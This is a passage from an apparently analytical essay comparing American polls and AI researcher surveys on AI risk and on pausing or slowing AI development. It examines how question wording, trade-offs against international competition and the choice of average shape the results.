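The closest is an online poll of Americans that Public First conducted for Politico on September 13–15, 2026. The figures here come from Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report in Chinese by a Russian state outlet, so the original wording may differ slightly. In the poll, 63 percent rated the risk that AI would destroy humanity as at least moderate, but only 48 percent wanted to halt development of more advanced AI. At least 15 percent therefore saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose to halt. Some of them may have thought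 the benefits were worth the risk, and others may have been undecided.

AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults on September 24–28, 2026. Labow reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports similar results for February, with 63 percent saying too quickly and 2 percent too slowly.

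However, people can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a pause, and their answers depend on the alternative the pollster offers. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a pause with a condition for ending it. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* comes from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, report polls in which people chose between two approaches.

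| Source and date of poll | Cautious option | Faster option | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verasight, July 30–August 4, 2025 (1,509 adults) | Temporarily pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | Oppose the pause | 67% to 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Develop advanced AI slowly, with heavy regulation | Develop it as quickly as possible | 73% to 5% |
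| Axios, 2025 | Go slowly and get AI right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs | Go quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that means mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Balara, December 2025 (registered voters) | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Sputnik, September 2026 | Let the US fall behind other countries to make AI safer | Take the risk so that the US leads | 43% to 37% |
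| Sputnik, September 2026 | Halt more advanced AI because current systems are advanced enough | Continue because of the benefits | 48% to 31% |

The polls that Balara and Sputnik report both set safety against international competition, but caution leads by about 60 points in the first and only 6 in the second. Voters in the first poll could choose caution without accepting that the US would lose its lead, while the second made that sacrifice explicit. The wording probably explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the polls took place nine months apart. Measures that require little sacrifice also get more support. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

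The options in the table leave out deaths from diseases that AI might cure. An optimist can fairly say that people might choose differently if they heard about a parent who would die during the delay. But Axios reports that the preference for going slowly is consistent across generations, so older Americans don't seem to want the early launch that Bostrom thinks would serve their interests. They may not expect AI to extend their lives, or they may care more about their grandchildren, a possibility Bostrom mentions.

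AI researchers may have become more cautious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, found disagreement about whether faster or slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity. In a newer survey, more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The two surveys asked different questions, so we can't use them to measure how much opinion changed, if it did.

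The wording of expert surveys is also disputed. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regrets taking part in the 2023 survey because it asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. The choice of average also matters. Kestin and Soares note that the median answer to one of the survey's extinction questions was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures.

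Even a perfectly worded poll of Americans would leave out about 96 percent of the people whose consent Häggström wants. By Jones's reasoning, people in the poorest countries have the most to gain from rapid growth, so they might accept more risk than Americans would if they expected to share in that growth.
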